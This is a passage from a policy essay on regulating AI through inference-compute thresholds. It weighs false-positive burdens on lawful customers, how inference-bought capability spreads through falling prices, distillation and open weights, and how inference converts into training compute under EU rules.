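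But reviewers make mistakes. If they misjudged 1% of the innocent accounts as malicious and the provider suspended those accounts, about 100 lawful customers would lose service, while the provider would stop at most five malicious accounts. Examining compute more closely wouldn't help the reviewers, since all 10,000 accounts have high totals.

### Whether misuse needs unusual compute

It may be far too generous to assume that half of the malicious accounts would be in the top 1%. Goemans and colleagues doubt that misuse would remain unusual enough for a cloud provider to notice, even when it benefits from heavy inference.

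Small increases in inference compute can matter a lot. Goemans and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which outperformed Gemini 3, a generally better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. An increase of that size would go unnoticed in practice, because an agent's token use can vary up to 30-fold between attempts at the same software repair.

The Erdős results also suggest that very difficult work need not stand out from ordinary heavy use. The most expensive successful attempt cost $1,384, less than a firm in Ramp's top 1% spends per employee in a week. The whole project cost about as much as a 31-employee firm in that group would spend in a month. Even the case that worries Ord, in which someone multiplies the inference on one answer by 100,000, would use less than a sixth as much compute as the Bun translation would on the same model.

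Mathematics is an imperfect comparison. Epoch AI could tolerate a very high failure rate because a computer identified the few correct proofs. Someone looking for flaws in software can often check results in a similar way, which makes repeated attempts worthwhile. Someone trying to make a biological weapon mostly can't, so a thousand answers are much less useful to them. Heavy inference therefore probably helps misuse most in computer security, where defenders have the same reason to use a lot of it.

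A threshold would work well if success at dangerous tasks stayed near zero at ordinary budgets and then rose steeply at budgets that few lawful users reach. Security tests repeated at several token budgets would be the most direct evidence of such a jump. The mathematics results don't show one. Astra solved two of the problems in all ten of its attempts, for $271 or less each time. It solved the other three in a third to a half of its attempts, for between $363 and $1,384. Epoch AI varied the setup as well as the budget, so these figures don't isolate the effect of budget, but they suggest that success becomes gradually more likely as spending rises over a range that many businesses can afford.

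Ordinary use is also growing fast, which adds to the doubt that misuse would remain exceptional. Altman said that a little over six years earlier, OpenAI's top user consumed about 100,000 tokens a month, a millionth of the current figure. Prices are falling too. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* puts the effective price of a million tokens at $0.68, down 41% from its peak in March 2026. A threshold fixed in FLOP would cover more ordinary customers every year. A threshold that always covered the top 1% of customers would avoid this, but a malicious project in the top 1% one year might be well inside the other 99% the next.

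### What lawful users would lose

According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, one strength of rules based on training is that they place burdens on large companies rather than on users. An inference threshold loses part of that advantage, and how much depends on what happens to accounts that exceed the threshold.

The most obvious problem is delay. If passing the threshold led to a two-week review, the review would have taken longer than the whole Bun translation. A pause in the middle could be worse than one at the start. When Sumner's agents finished the first version of the code, none of it worked, and they needed several more days of fixing errors and running tests to make it useful. Someone who lost access at that point would have paid for a large amount of code they couldn't use.

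Reviewers would also need to see what the customer was doing. That would matter little for Bun, whose work is public. A drug company would be much less willing to show an outsider the molecules it is considering, and a mathematician might not want to reveal a nearly finished proof. Many firms would avoid the review by staying below the threshold.

They could do this by using less reasoning on each task, but that might leave some problems unsolved. Three of the five Erdős problems that Astra solved cost more than $300 in every successful attempt, so a firm limit at that level would have prevented those solutions. Companies already make similar cuts to save money. SemiAnalysis describes monthly token budgets that range from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars, and companies that have switched staff to cheaper default models. A legal threshold would give companies another reason to economise,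 even on work where the extra reasoning was worth its price.

Small organisations would probably cut back the most, since large companies can afford staff to handle reviews. Ord told 80,000 Hours that inference scaling will make access to AI less equal anyway, because better answers cost more each time.

I would worry most about losing testing. In Sumner's trial run, each file had one agent to write the code, two to criticise it and one to make corrections. If all four agents used about the same compute, removing the critics would have halved the total. The program would still have been finished, but it would have been less safe, because the critics caught errors in code that compiled and looked plausible. One of those errors would have made the program use memory it had already released. After the translation, Bun's team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review and kept an automated search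 for faults running day and night. The search passes the bugs it finds to Claude.

Defenders can easily need more compute than attackers, because a defender has to check the whole program while an attacker needs only one flaw. The accounting rules discussed earlier would exclude safety work from the count only if it were done solely to reduce risks to society. It isn't clear that a company checking its own product for bugs would qualify, and an attacker could describe a search for flaws in the same way.

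### Using the threshold as a first filter

Supporters can reply that none of this follows if crossing the threshold only starts a sorting process. Most users might only have to fill in a form asking what their project is for. If the form took an hour, the 10,000 flagged customers would spend a total of 10,000 hours on it, which is tolerable. The five malicious customers would presumably lie. Their answers could help investigators later, but the form would stop few people determined to do harm.

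Other versions would do more to narrow the search. The figures below keep the million accounts and ten malicious ones, and add three invented assumptions:

- The provider has already verified the businesses behind 9,500 of the 10,000 flagged accounts, and none of these is malicious.
- A classifier that scans prompts and outputs detects 90% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones.
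- 10,000 of the million accounts do work in risky fields such as computer security and biology. They include four of the ten malicious accounts, and half of those four are among the top 1% of users in these fields.

| Version of the rule | Accounts a person reviews | Malicious accounts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Review everyone in the top 1% | 10,000 | 5 |
| Exempt verified businesses | 500 | 5 |
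| Scan the content of the top 1%, then review | about 15 | 4 or 5 |
| Review the top 1% in risky fields only | 100 | 2 |
| Scan the content of every account, with no compute threshold | about 1,009 | 9 |

Combining compute with content, as Goemans and colleagues suggest, works very well on these assumptions. Reviewers would look at only about three accounts for each malicious one they found. The provider would also scan 10,000 accounts instead of a million, which is a gain for privacy.

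However, the combined rule works mainly because of the classifier. Without the compute threshold, the classifier would find nine malicious accounts instead of four or five, and reviewers would have about 1,000 more accounts to examine. At two hours each, that would take one person a little over a year. If malicious accounts used no more compute than others, the combined rule would find almost none of them, while the classifier alone would still find nine. A provider that can lawfully scan everyone's content would do better without the compute threshold, unless its classifier raised far more false alarms than this one.

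Limiting the rule to risky fields would spare most businesses, and the Bun translation would probably be exempt. The burden would fall on security researchers and biologists, including many of the people working on defences. The rule would also miss the six malicious accounts outside those fields. To decide which customers worked in the risky fields, the provider would need to know something about each customer's work.

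Exempting verified businesses is attractive because a small number of customers account for most of the spending. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic has more than 1,000 customers who each pay over $1 million a year, and a provider can get to know that many. It could clear a software company or a university once and review it again only if its use changed sharply. This would remove most of the delay for established users, but a new firm with an ambitious project would still have to wait.

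The exemption is much less reliable for companies that give others access to the model. Anthropic could easily verify that Cursor is a real business with a good reason to use billions of tokens, but it would learn nothing from this about the people using Cursor. Cursor would have to check its own users, and would find it just as hard to identify the malicious ones.

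## How capability bought with inference spreads

Opponents also argue that an inference threshold may be less necessary than it seems. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but if a system performs well only with a lot of inference compute, every user has to pay for that compute on every task. Such capability should therefore spread more slowly, even without a law. Ord gives the fullest account of this reasoning, though he doesn't present it as an argument against inference thresholds, and he notes an important exception.

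### Ord's argument

Suppose a developer can reach some level of performance either by training a much better model or by giving its existing model 100 times more inference on each task. If it trains the better model, it pays most of the extra cost once, and anyone who later gets the weights benefits without sharing that cost. If it relies on inference, anyone who gets the weights must still pay 100 times the usual price on each task to match that performance.

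Ord concludes that heavy reliance on inference makes stolen weights somewhat less valuable. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run at the EU threshold costs about $7 million. A thief who wants to run ten million tasks at $1 each would spend $10 million on inference, so stealing the weights would save about 41% of the $17 million the project would otherwise cost. At $100 a task, inference would cost $1 billion and the theft would save less than 1%. These figures assume the thief could have trained an equivalent model for $7 million. Someone who lacks the expertise to do so, or whom the developer would refuse as a customer, may still want the weights very much.

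Open-weight models lose some of their importance for the same reason, since the developer gives away the weights but not the computation.

Heavy inference also limits how many copies of a new model can run at once. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a leading model could run millions of copies of it. If each copy needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. The first systems to match human workers might then cost more than the workers, which would give governments some time to study the systems before businesses adopted them widely.

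The 1% figure is probably too low when the comparison is with an equally capable model that relies on training, because that model would be larger and need more compute to run. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the first version of Ord's essay, gives a rule of thumb that 100 times more inference improves capability about as much as 25 times more training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues assume in *The Price of Progress* (2025) that a model's size grows roughly with the square root of its training compute. The larger model would then have about five times as many parameters and use about five times as much compute per token. The system that relies on inference could therefore do about 5% as many tasks as the larger model, which is still a big reduction.

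Ord makes an exception for the case mentioned earlier, in which someone wants help with a chemical or biological weapon and needs only a few answers. Inference scaling may even help such a person, because more models can reach the level they need. The passages on weights in the first version of the essay, from February 2025, suggest that open-weight models could become much less valuable and also less dangerous, and they do not mention this exception. The October version qualifies the claim with "somewhat" and adds the exception.

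### One task and a million tasks

To see how much the exception matters, suppose a task costs $1 at the normal inference budget and $1,000 at a thousand times that budget.

| Number of tasks | Cost at the normal budget | Cost at 1,000 times the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $1,000 |
| 100 | $100 | $100,000 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | $10 million |
| 1 million | $1 million | $1 billion |

Many individuals could afford $1,000 for one attempt. Even if only one attempt in fifty succeeded, a success would cost $50,000 on average, which a small group could raise. But a company would need a billion dollars to spend $1,000 on an answer for each of a million customers, and it would almost certainly give them ordinary answers instead.

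People who own their hardware are similarly limited by how many chips they have. At a thousand times the normal budget, one long agent task would occupy the eight-chip server from the earlier example for about seven weeks. A million such tasks would occupy roughly a million H100s for a year.

However, those chips don't have to be in one place. Ord points out that inference is much easier than training to distribute across locations, and that more companies can supply it. He therefore expects customer checks, data centre monitoring and export controls to become less effective at controlling the spread of AI.

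Spending more also doesn't always improve results. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) describes tests of five models on accounting tasks at budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50 per task. Scores rose with the budget, but at $50 the models used on average only 64.7% of it, and the limit constrained at most 16.9% of any model's runs. With $1,000 per task, these agents would probably leave most of the money unspent. Using it would require a better method, such as running many attempts and choosing among them, so the real obstacle for rare users is know-how rather than price.

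### How fast the price falls

The cost of a given result falls over time, so a barrier made of cost is temporary. If the price falls by the same factor every year:

years until the $1,000 task costs $1 = log(1,000) ÷ log(annual factor)

A fivefold fall each year would take 4.3 years, a tenfold fall 3 years and a fiftyfold fall 1.8 years. Published estimates span this range and extend well outside it, largely because researchers measure different things.

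Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that reached fixed scores on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across other scores, the annual fall ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, and Epoch AI cautions that the fastest falls were also the most recent and might not last. These figures can overstate how much cheaper an answer has become, though, because newer models often write far more tokens before they answer.

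Gundlach and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the price of tokens by the number each model used to complete a benchmark. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. This estimate covers only the models that offered the best value at the time, which is reasonable here because a buyer who just wants the result will look for the cheapest model that can produce it. The rate also depended on difficulty. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the cost of the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

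Epoch AI more recently estimated that the cost of completing tasks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. This estimate is the closest match to the example because it covers different models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

Two other studies found much slower declines. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) sorted models into price tiers and found that token prices halved every 1.10 years in the economy tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. The models in each tier also improved, so the price of a fixed capability fell faster than these figures show.

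In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) did adjust for improving quality, by estimating each model's capability from its benchmark scores and calculating how list prices changed at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token fell about 40% a year, though the 95% interval is wide, from 10% to 59%. Zhu's index is meant for economic statistics, so it covers every model on the market, including many that a careful buyer would avoid.

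| Estimate | What it follows | Annual fall | Years from $1,000 to $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, tokens | Price per token at GPT-4's level on science questions | 40-fold | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, tasks | Cost of completing tasks | 13-fold | 2.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed benchmark score | 5-fold to 10-fold | 3 to 4.3 |
| Du | Price per token within a tier | 1.6-fold to 1.9-fold | 11 to 15 |
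| Zhu | Price per token at constant capability, all models | 1.7-fold | 13.5 |

The estimates based on tasks and scores fit the question best, and they suggest a delay of roughly three to four years. But Zhu's results are a reason for caution, because even the price of the cheapest listing above a fixed level of capability fell by only 37% to 57% a year, depending on the level. All of the decline in the main index came in 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. The data did not establish any decline in the price per completed task.

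That last result is weaker than it sounds. Zhu measured how many tokens each model used per task only once, in July or August 2026, and applied that figure to every earlier month. The data also covered just 14 of the 87 models behind the 13-fold estimate. Zhu accepts that the data cannot test the result.

The pause in 2026 may also have been short. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model, by 80%, and that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5.

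The newest results get more expensive even as old ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the leading models on benchmarks rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. About half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending on inference. So the barrier doesn't permanently disappear after three years, because each new level of performance may start out expensive before it gets cheaper.

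Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputes that this makes AI less affordable. It argues that costs per task have risen because models now complete longer tasks, which would also cost more if people did them. Leading models cost about 3% as much as human labour on tasks they succeed at half the time, and that ratio has not grown. Even if the figure covers only a single attempt, each success would cost about 6% as much as human labour, because half the attempts fail.

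This is a good answer to the worry that ordinary inference costs will hold back adoption. Cost is still a barrier at a thousand times the ordinary budget, where a task that normally costs 3% of a person's pay would cost 30 times that pay. Businesses would rarely spend that much unless no person could do the work.

### Turning inference into weights

Prices fall mostly because new models replace old ones, and much less because the old ones get cheaper. In each of the three months when Zhu's index fell most, listings already on the market moved it by no more than 0.2%, and new models accounted for nearly all of the decline. The cost of running the same weights will therefore fall much more slowly than the estimates above suggest, though someone who waits for better weights may get the same result with far less computation.

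Distillation is one way to make such weights. A developer runs a strong model on many problems, using a lot of inference compute, and collects its answers. The developer discards the bad ones, ideally with an automatic check such as a test suite or a proof checker, then trains another model, or a fresh copy of the same one, to produce the remaining answers directly. If this works, the new model can do with little inference compute some of what the old one could do only with a lot.

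Ord's account of AlphaGo Zero shows the whole process. The program began with a network that knew nothing about Go. Two copies played 25,000 games against each other, each using a search through possible moves that called the network thousands of times. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game, and repeated the cycle with the improved network. Ord's figures imply about 1,160 rounds.

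By the end, the network alone played at professional level, having learned entirely from games played with the search. But it was still 2,130 Elo points weaker than the same network with the search, and under the Elo formula a player that far behind should win about one game in 200,000. Distillation had stored much of the search in the weights but lost most of the search's advantage. Somebody who copied the network and knew the search method could recover the rest, but only by running the search on every move.

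DeepSeek-R1 is an early example among language models. DeepSeek released it in January 2025 along with six smaller models, made by fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had written. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Of the smaller models, the one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and the one with 7 billion scored 55.5%. When DeepSeek instead trained a 32-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning (rewarding it for correct answers), without R1's examples, that model scored only 47%.

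The distilled models lost some accuracy, with smaller models losing more, and they still reasoned at length. R1 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the 32-billion-parameter model needed nearly as much computation per token, though it took far less memory and could run on much less powerful hardware. The 7-billion-parameter model needed about a fifth as much computation per token as R1. DeepSeek had mainly transferred the skill of using inference well, and each user still had to run the inference.

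There may be a general limit to how much distillation can shorten reasoning. In a reply to Ord, Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning unlocks new tasks largely by teaching a model to use longer outputs productively. Harder tasks often need more steps. Distillation can remove steps that were wasteful or that the model can learn to skip, but it can't remove steps the task requires, such as repairing each fault in a program that has a hundred of them.

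Someone also has to pay for the examples. At $1,000 each, 100,000 examples would cost $100 million. A distilled model that did the same task for $1 would recover that cost after about 100,000 tasks. While generating the examples, the distiller is therefore a wide user and faces the full barrier that Ord describes. But only one organisation has to overcome it. If that organisation publishes the weights, everyone else can get the capability for the cost of downloading them, just as if it had come from an expensive training run.

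Distillation should work best where a computer can pick out the correct answers. Developers can collect a hundred thousand verified proofs or working programs, but they can't easily verify that many laboratory protocols. Ord thinks distillation may also work in less clear-cut fields, for instance by generating many essays, editing them heavily and keeping the best.

More recent evidence is consistent with developers training models to do what once took extra inference, but doesn't prove it. Zhu attributes 43% of the fall in the index in September 2025 to GPT-5 nano and 21% to GPT-5 mini, both small versions of a larger model. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation as one possible reason why the cost of the highest scores falls fastest, along with designs in which only some of a model's parameters handle each token. Neither study shows how the developers trained their models.

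In October 2025, Ord was doubtful about repeating the cycle many times with language models, as DeepMind had done with AlphaGo Zero. He thought it might plateau quickly or take years of engineering, and he had not seen an AI company make it work. But a single round of distillation is enough to weaken his argument about weights, because everyone who downloads the resulting model benefits from one organisation's spending on inference.

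### Copying the method

A method of using inference is even easier to copy than weights. Goemans and colleagues write that once people know the recipe for a scaffold, or harness, it "proliferates freely". A harness may be only a few thousand lines of code, and others can often rebuild it from a published description.

Goemans and colleagues give the example of Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent based on a language model to find a previously unknown security flaw. Google also had the advantage of having developed the model, but many outside groups have since built systems that help find such flaws automatically. They also cite cases in which people with few resources built complicated scaffolds.

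Good methods reduce cost as well as raise performance. In ARC Prize's tests, a better harness gave GPT-6 Astra higher scores for less money. An operator who adopts a method like that pays less for each task without waiting for new chips or a new model. Groups that copy a good search strategy also avoid the cost of discovering it, which may include paying for hundreds of failed designs.

A group still needs some expertise and enough inference compute to test the system it has built. It also needs a model good enough to benefit. Goemans and colleagues note that scaling inference on earlier models was not very effective, and that reinforcement learning made later ones much more responsive to it. A scaffold that works well with a 2026 model might do almost nothing for one from 2023, so the method is most useful to people who can also get recent weights.

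### How far behind open-weight models are

They can get such weights fairly soon. In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading models, according to an article in the National Law Review. In July it found GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. The gap on any particular dangerous task could be longer or shorter than these overall estimates.

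Smaller models take a little longer to catch up. In a review of its work in 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. An individual can buy such a card, but it would be very slow at a task needing a thousand times the normal inference.

People also use these models on a large scale. The National Law Review reports that Chinese models, the best of which are mostly open-weight, handled about 61% of the tokens passing through OpenRouter in mid-2026. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and tend to care about price, so they aren't typical of all businesses. But the figure shows that the cost of inference doesn't prevent people with ordinary budgets from widely using downloadable models.

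The lag matters because a government can still restrict a closed model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and foreign users did not regain access to Fable until 1 July. Nobody could have suspended access to GLM-5.2 in this way, because its weights were already on other people's machines.

A short lag doesn't show how the capability spread. Z.ai might have caught up by training on more or better data, distilling a stronger model's outputs, teaching its model to reason for longer, or copying another company's published method. Each could have led to a similar evaluation result, but they have very different implications for Ord's argument. If an open model matches a closed one at the same inference budget, its weights have caught up, so users get the capability at little extra cost. If it needs fifty times as many tokens,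 they have to pay for the extra inference on every task.

A single lag in months combines these cases, but tests at several levels of inference compute could separate them. An evaluator could record how much compute each model uses per solved task and see whether the open model catches up only when it uses more. Running last year's open model in this year's best harness would show how much of the improvement came from the method.

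The lag can also overstate how much protection the delay gives against someone with only a few important tasks. Evaluators usually compare models at similar, fairly ordinary token budgets. Such a user can make up part of an eight-month gap by using more tokens, as DeepSeek-V3.2 did against Gemini 3, at least until the open model's performance plateaus.

### Wide use and rare use

Weights and methods spread much faster than cheap inference. Suppose a leading closed model can do a task only with $1,000 of inference, a thousand times the normal budget, and an open-weight model can do the same eight months later. If the price falls tenfold a year, the task will then cost about $215, and it will take more than two further years to reach $1. During this time anyone can get the weights, but the price prevents people from using the capability millions of times.

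Ord's claim therefore holds for wide use, in the sense that wide use is delayed. With a thousandfold premium, the estimates based on tasks and benchmark scores imply a delay of roughly three to four years, and Zhu's figures allow for a much longer one. A hundredfold premium would take two-thirds as long to disappear. Successful distillation could end the delay early for a particular kind of task. The delay would matter for harms that depend on volume, such as personalised fraud against millions of people or the sudden replacement of a large workforce, and it would give rules based on training compute more time to work against those harms.

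The cost of inference is a weak barrier to rare use. A person who needs ten answers would pay $10,000 on the first day if the developer would sell to them. If it wouldn't, they would pay about $2,150 to use open weights eight months later. The six to eight month wait for open weights holds them back more than the cost does. Performance plateaus and lack of skill may stop them too, but published methods help with both.

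Many serious harms fall between these extremes. An attacker who wanted to search 10,000 programs for flaws at a thousand times the normal budget would need $10 million, which a state could easily afford but most criminals could not. A year later, after prices had fallen tenfold, the same search would cost $1 million and more criminal groups could afford it, though the programs' defenders would also pay the lower price.

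## How much training thresholds still catch

If heavy inference keeps a capability too expensive for wide use, regulators who rely on training compute thresholds have more time to deal with it. But that time is useful only if the thresholds cover the right models. A developer could in principle train a model just under a threshold and make up the difference with more inference, so the threshold's value depends on how much training a given amount of inference can replace.

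### The exchange rate and its limits

Most of the figures in this debate go back to a study that predates reasoning models. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, examined techniques such as searching through possible moves, or generating many answers and keeping the best. For each technique, they looked for combinations of training and inference compute that gave the same performance. Their estimates, relative to models such as GPT-4, vary with the task:

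| Kind of task | Extra inference per answer | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that need no special facts or skills | 10 to 100 times | about 10-fold |
| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning or easier sub-tasks | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100-fold |
| Tasks where a computer can cheaply check many attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold |

They had seen the last rate only in programming and formal mathematics. The middle rate is already large, since 100-fold is roughly the gap in training compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

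Each way of substituting inference compute for training compute works only within a limited range. Where checking answers takes a lot of resources, generating more answers replaced at most a tenfold increase in training compute, and required about 28 times as much inference compute. Combining techniques usually helps less than the sum of their separate effects, because they often improve the model in the same way.

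The rate at which search can replace training also changes with skill. In the board game Hex, weak programs needed about 40 times as much search to replace a tenfold increase in training, while strong programs needed only 13 times as much to replace a 40-fold increase. Near perfect play, no amount of training could replace the search.

Ord takes from this work that ten times the inference can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times the pre-training. This is the first row of the table turned around. If it takes between 10 and 100 times the inference to replace a tenfold increase in training, then ten times the inference is worth between about 3 and 10 times the training. The version of the essay published by Forethought gives the rule of thumb mentioned earlier as a formula, which falls within that range:

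effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

In Ord's illustration, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference, or four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The formula gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the 10^27 he states.

However, this assumes the rate holds through four consecutive tenfold increases. On Villalobos and Atkinson's figures, it holds that long only where a computer can check the answers, and even there a 1,000-fold saving takes at least 100,000 times the inference. For most other tasks, performance would level off well before the model reached 10^27. Ord also says gains often plateau after a few orders of magnitude.

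### Measurements on reasoning models

Developers now train models to make good use of long reasoning, so the old rates might no longer apply. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) checked those rates against public results for four tests, which cover graduate-level science, competition mathematics, very difficult expert questions and reasoning about long documents. The study was part of a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose draft treaty relies on training thresholds.

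Ruiloba Portilla grouped models by estimated training compute and by the number of tokens they used, then averaged the ten best scores in each group. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to score 70%, about 14 times the 111,300 needed by models trained with about 10^25 FLOP. That is a difference of 1.2 orders of magnitude. Ruiloba Portilla gives 1.4, which would mean a ratio of 25, but the token counts support the lower figure. Both figures are within the range from 2023.

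The agreement is encouraging, but the evidence for it is limited. Each group contains different models, so one group may do better because its models are newer or had better data. Most of the training figures for closed models are outside estimates. Smaller models also usually use less computation per token, so the difference in FLOP is probably less than 14-fold. Most importantly, the study leaves out repeated sampling, where Villalobos and Atkinson found by far the largest savings, so the new data provide little evidence about programming or formal proofs with thousands of attempts.

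A cleaner comparison is between two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released on the same day. Epoch AI estimates that the larger one took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about nine times as much as the smaller. Users can set either model to low, medium or high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it also gained about five times as much from the same proportional increase in tokens. The smaller model gained more from extra tokens on some tests, including tau2-bench, but the larger one generally gained more on the harder tests.

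On those harder tests, extra inference widened the gap between the two models. This is good evidence that, as Ord expects, the strongest systems will combine large training runs with heavy inference, although it comes from only one pair of models.

Ruiloba Portilla found plateaus in every half-year period examined. Scores levelled off or fell beyond some number of tokens, and the run that used the most tokens usually didn't score highest. But on most tests the best-scoring runs have used more tokens over time, so newer models can benefit from larger token budgets before their scores level off. There is too little data to show whether the exchange rate itself is changing. A regulator who relied on today's plateaus would need to keep measuring them.

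### A rule for converting inference into training

With a known exchange rate, a law could convert inference into training compute and add it to the total. Pistillo and Villalobos propose this in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. Their rule has three steps:

1. Estimate the normal inference compute for a model of that size, which is the square root of its training compute or slightly less.
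2. Measure how far the inference compute per request exceeds this.
3. Convert the excess into an equivalent increase in training compute, and treat the model as over the threshold if the increased total would be.

For most tasks, Villalobos and co-authors count two to three orders of magnitude of excess inference compute as equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of training compute. For mathematics and coding, they count five to six orders of magnitude as equivalent to three to four. These conversion rates come from the 2023 study, which Villalobos also co-wrote, so their use here is not independent support for that study.

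In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP normally uses about 10^11 FLOP for inference, but its developer uses 10^15. They describe this as an increase of three orders of magnitude, though it is four, and treat it as equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of training. That brings the total to 10^26 FLOP, above the EU threshold of 10^25. The mistake doesn't change the outcome, because the model needs only one extra order of magnitude of training to reach the threshold.

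A bigger problem is that the rule measures compute per request, but its baseline of 10^11 FLOP is roughly what a model of that size uses to produce one token. An ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 10^14 FLOP, 1,000 times the baseline. Read literally, the rule would put almost every model trained with 10^24 FLOP over the EU threshold when it writes a few paragraphs. The rule needs a figure for the normal length of an answer, and that length differs greatly between a translation and a coding job.

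Pistillo and Villalobos doubt that developers would find it worthwhile to avoid a threshold this way, because extra inference makes every interaction more expensive. They also question how a threshold would be enforced in mathematics and coding. If inference can replace three to four orders of magnitude of training compute, models trained with only 10^21 or 10^22 FLOP could count as being over the EU threshold. Hundreds of models had passed 10^23 FLOP by the end of 2024, and even more had passed 10^22, so a regulator would have to monitor how people used all of them.

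In the Forethought version, Ord objected to including inference in any threshold. He argued that training thresholds regulate dangerous objects, while a threshold that included inference would regulate dangerous uses of objects, which is harder. Under the conversion rule, the same weights could be covered when one customer used them and exempt when another did.

### When the saving runs out

The first of Pistillo and Villalobos's doubts is easy to test with numbers. A developer who avoids a larger training run saves compute once but pays for extra inference on every query:

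break-even number of queries = training compute saved ÷ extra inference compute per query

Suppose a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses extra inference to match one trained with 10^25, which reduces training compute by 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The smaller model has 50 billion active parameters and normally uses 1,000 tokens per query, or 10^14 FLOP. If ten times the inference improves performance as much as ten times the training, the model needs 10 times its normal inference. If it improves performance only as much as three times the training, the model needs about 125 times. The table also includes the 14-fold ratio from the GPQA results. The last column assumes a billion queries a day, which at 1,000 tokens each matches the trillion tokens a day in the earlier example of a popular deployment.

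| Inference per query | Extra FLOP per query | Break-even, queries | Break-even, days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times normal | 9 × 10^14 | 10 billion | 10 |
| 14 times normal | 1.3 × 10^15 | 6.9 billion | 7 |
| 125 times normal | 1.2 × 10^16 | about 700 million | less than 1 |

These figures don't include the extra compute the larger model needs to answer each query. If that model had about three times as many active parameters, the first figure would rise to 13 billion queries and the last would hardly change.

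A popular service would therefore lose money within days by replacing training compute with inference. At the price Heim and Koessler give for training, the developer would save about $6.3 million in total. Assuming the same price per FLOP, the extra inference would cost roughly $600,000 a day at 10 times the normal amount and $8.7 million a day at 125 times. The developer would also avoid the legal duties, but few companies would pay that much to avoid an evaluation and some reporting.

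Companies that serve many users have good reason to make the opposite trade. They train a smaller model on more data than would make the best use of training compute, because the smaller model costs less to run. Villalobos and Atkinson found that this could cut inference compute by a factor of about five while multiplying training compute by 16. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months, relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute. This practice raises the training compute used to reach a given level of performance, so the models that most people use become more likely to cross a threshold.

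When a model is used rarely, the extra inference is tiny compared with the training it saves. Someone who asks 10,000 questions at 125 times the normal inference uses about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP more than usual, roughly 1/70,000 of the training compute saved. If the weights are open, this person didn't pay for the training either. The extra inference is also comparatively small for a company that uses a model only for its own research. Villalobos and Atkinson expected AI companies to have much more capable versions of their models that used too much inference to offer to the public.

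A service could also use heavy inference for only some queries. If it spent 125 times the normal amount on 1% of them, it would take about 73 billion queries to use up the saving, or more than two months at a billion a day. That may be long enough to make the approach attractive when companies replace their models every few months. The extra inference is therefore a strong deterrent to avoiding a training threshold for a mass service that needs it on every query, but a much weaker one for a service that needs it occasionally.

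### What counts as training compute

Training thresholds also still catch some of the new inference compute, because part of it is used during training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at problems, and generating them is inference. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4, in which case a law that counted only pre-training would have missed about half of the total.

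The European Commission (2025) tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including any that directly contributes to updating its parameters. The guidelines don't mention reinforcement learning by name, but it updates the parameters, so the rule covers it. The compute used to generate the model's attempts during reinforcement learning probably counts too, because it contributes to the model's capabilities and the guidelines treat synthetic data similarly. If a developer generates 100 private synthetic samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

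| Counted towards the EU threshold | Not counted |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Evaluations and red-teaming (attempts to make the model misbehave) |
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Synthetic data that anyone can access |
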